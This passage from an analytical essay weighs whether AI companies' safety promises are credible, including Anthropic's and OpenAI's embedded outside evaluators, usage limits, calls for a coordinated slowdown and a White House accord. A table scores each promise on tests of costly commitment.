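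Outsiders can better judge the companies' arguments about measures if they can see each company's figures on them. Kaplan published figures on a measure that Anthropic disliked, which made it easier to check whether the objections were self-serving. A company with something to hide would more likely have objected without publishing its figures.

### The tests applied to each promise

| Promise | What it pays, and when | Dearer if insincere? | Visible breach? | Can change it alone? | Costs rivals more? |
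|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Access and staff time since August, and some awkward findings | Yes, as a company with more to hide risks more | Partly, since METR can disclose redactions | Yes | Only if a law makes rivals match it |
| Anthropic's 14-day limit | Possibly research time, now | Probably | Only to people inside | Yes | No |
| Amodei's coordinated slowdown | Nothing until others agree | No | There is nothing to breach yet | Yes | Yes, if rivals were catching up |
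| The White House accord | Auditors' fees and staff time, of no set amount | Hardly | Whether an auditor exists, but not how good it is | Yes | Not obviously |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Access since November | Yes, for the same reason as at Anthropic | Partly, if the assessors report it | Probably, when the agreements end | No |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nothing until others agree | No | Only once there is an agreed measure | Yes | Depends on the measure |

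The access Anthropic gave its outside evaluators is the most informative evidence so far. The company granted it before it had to, and the evaluators have published a criticism and a correction that it presumably did not want. The redactions make this evidence considerably less valuable, because a company with damaging information to hide could have used the same right to remove it, and METR could only have reported that something was missing. OpenAI's arrangement deserves similar credit in principle, but its assessors have had only a few weeks.

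Observers can infer almost nothing about motive from the calls for coordination. Anthropic and OpenAI can each ask for a joint limit knowing that the other wants a different one, that competition law is an obstacle and that the president is opposed. A sincere company would also have to ask for a joint limit, because no developer can cause a general slowdown alone. Observers could infer more if agreement were close and the company accepted a measure that put it at a disadvantage.
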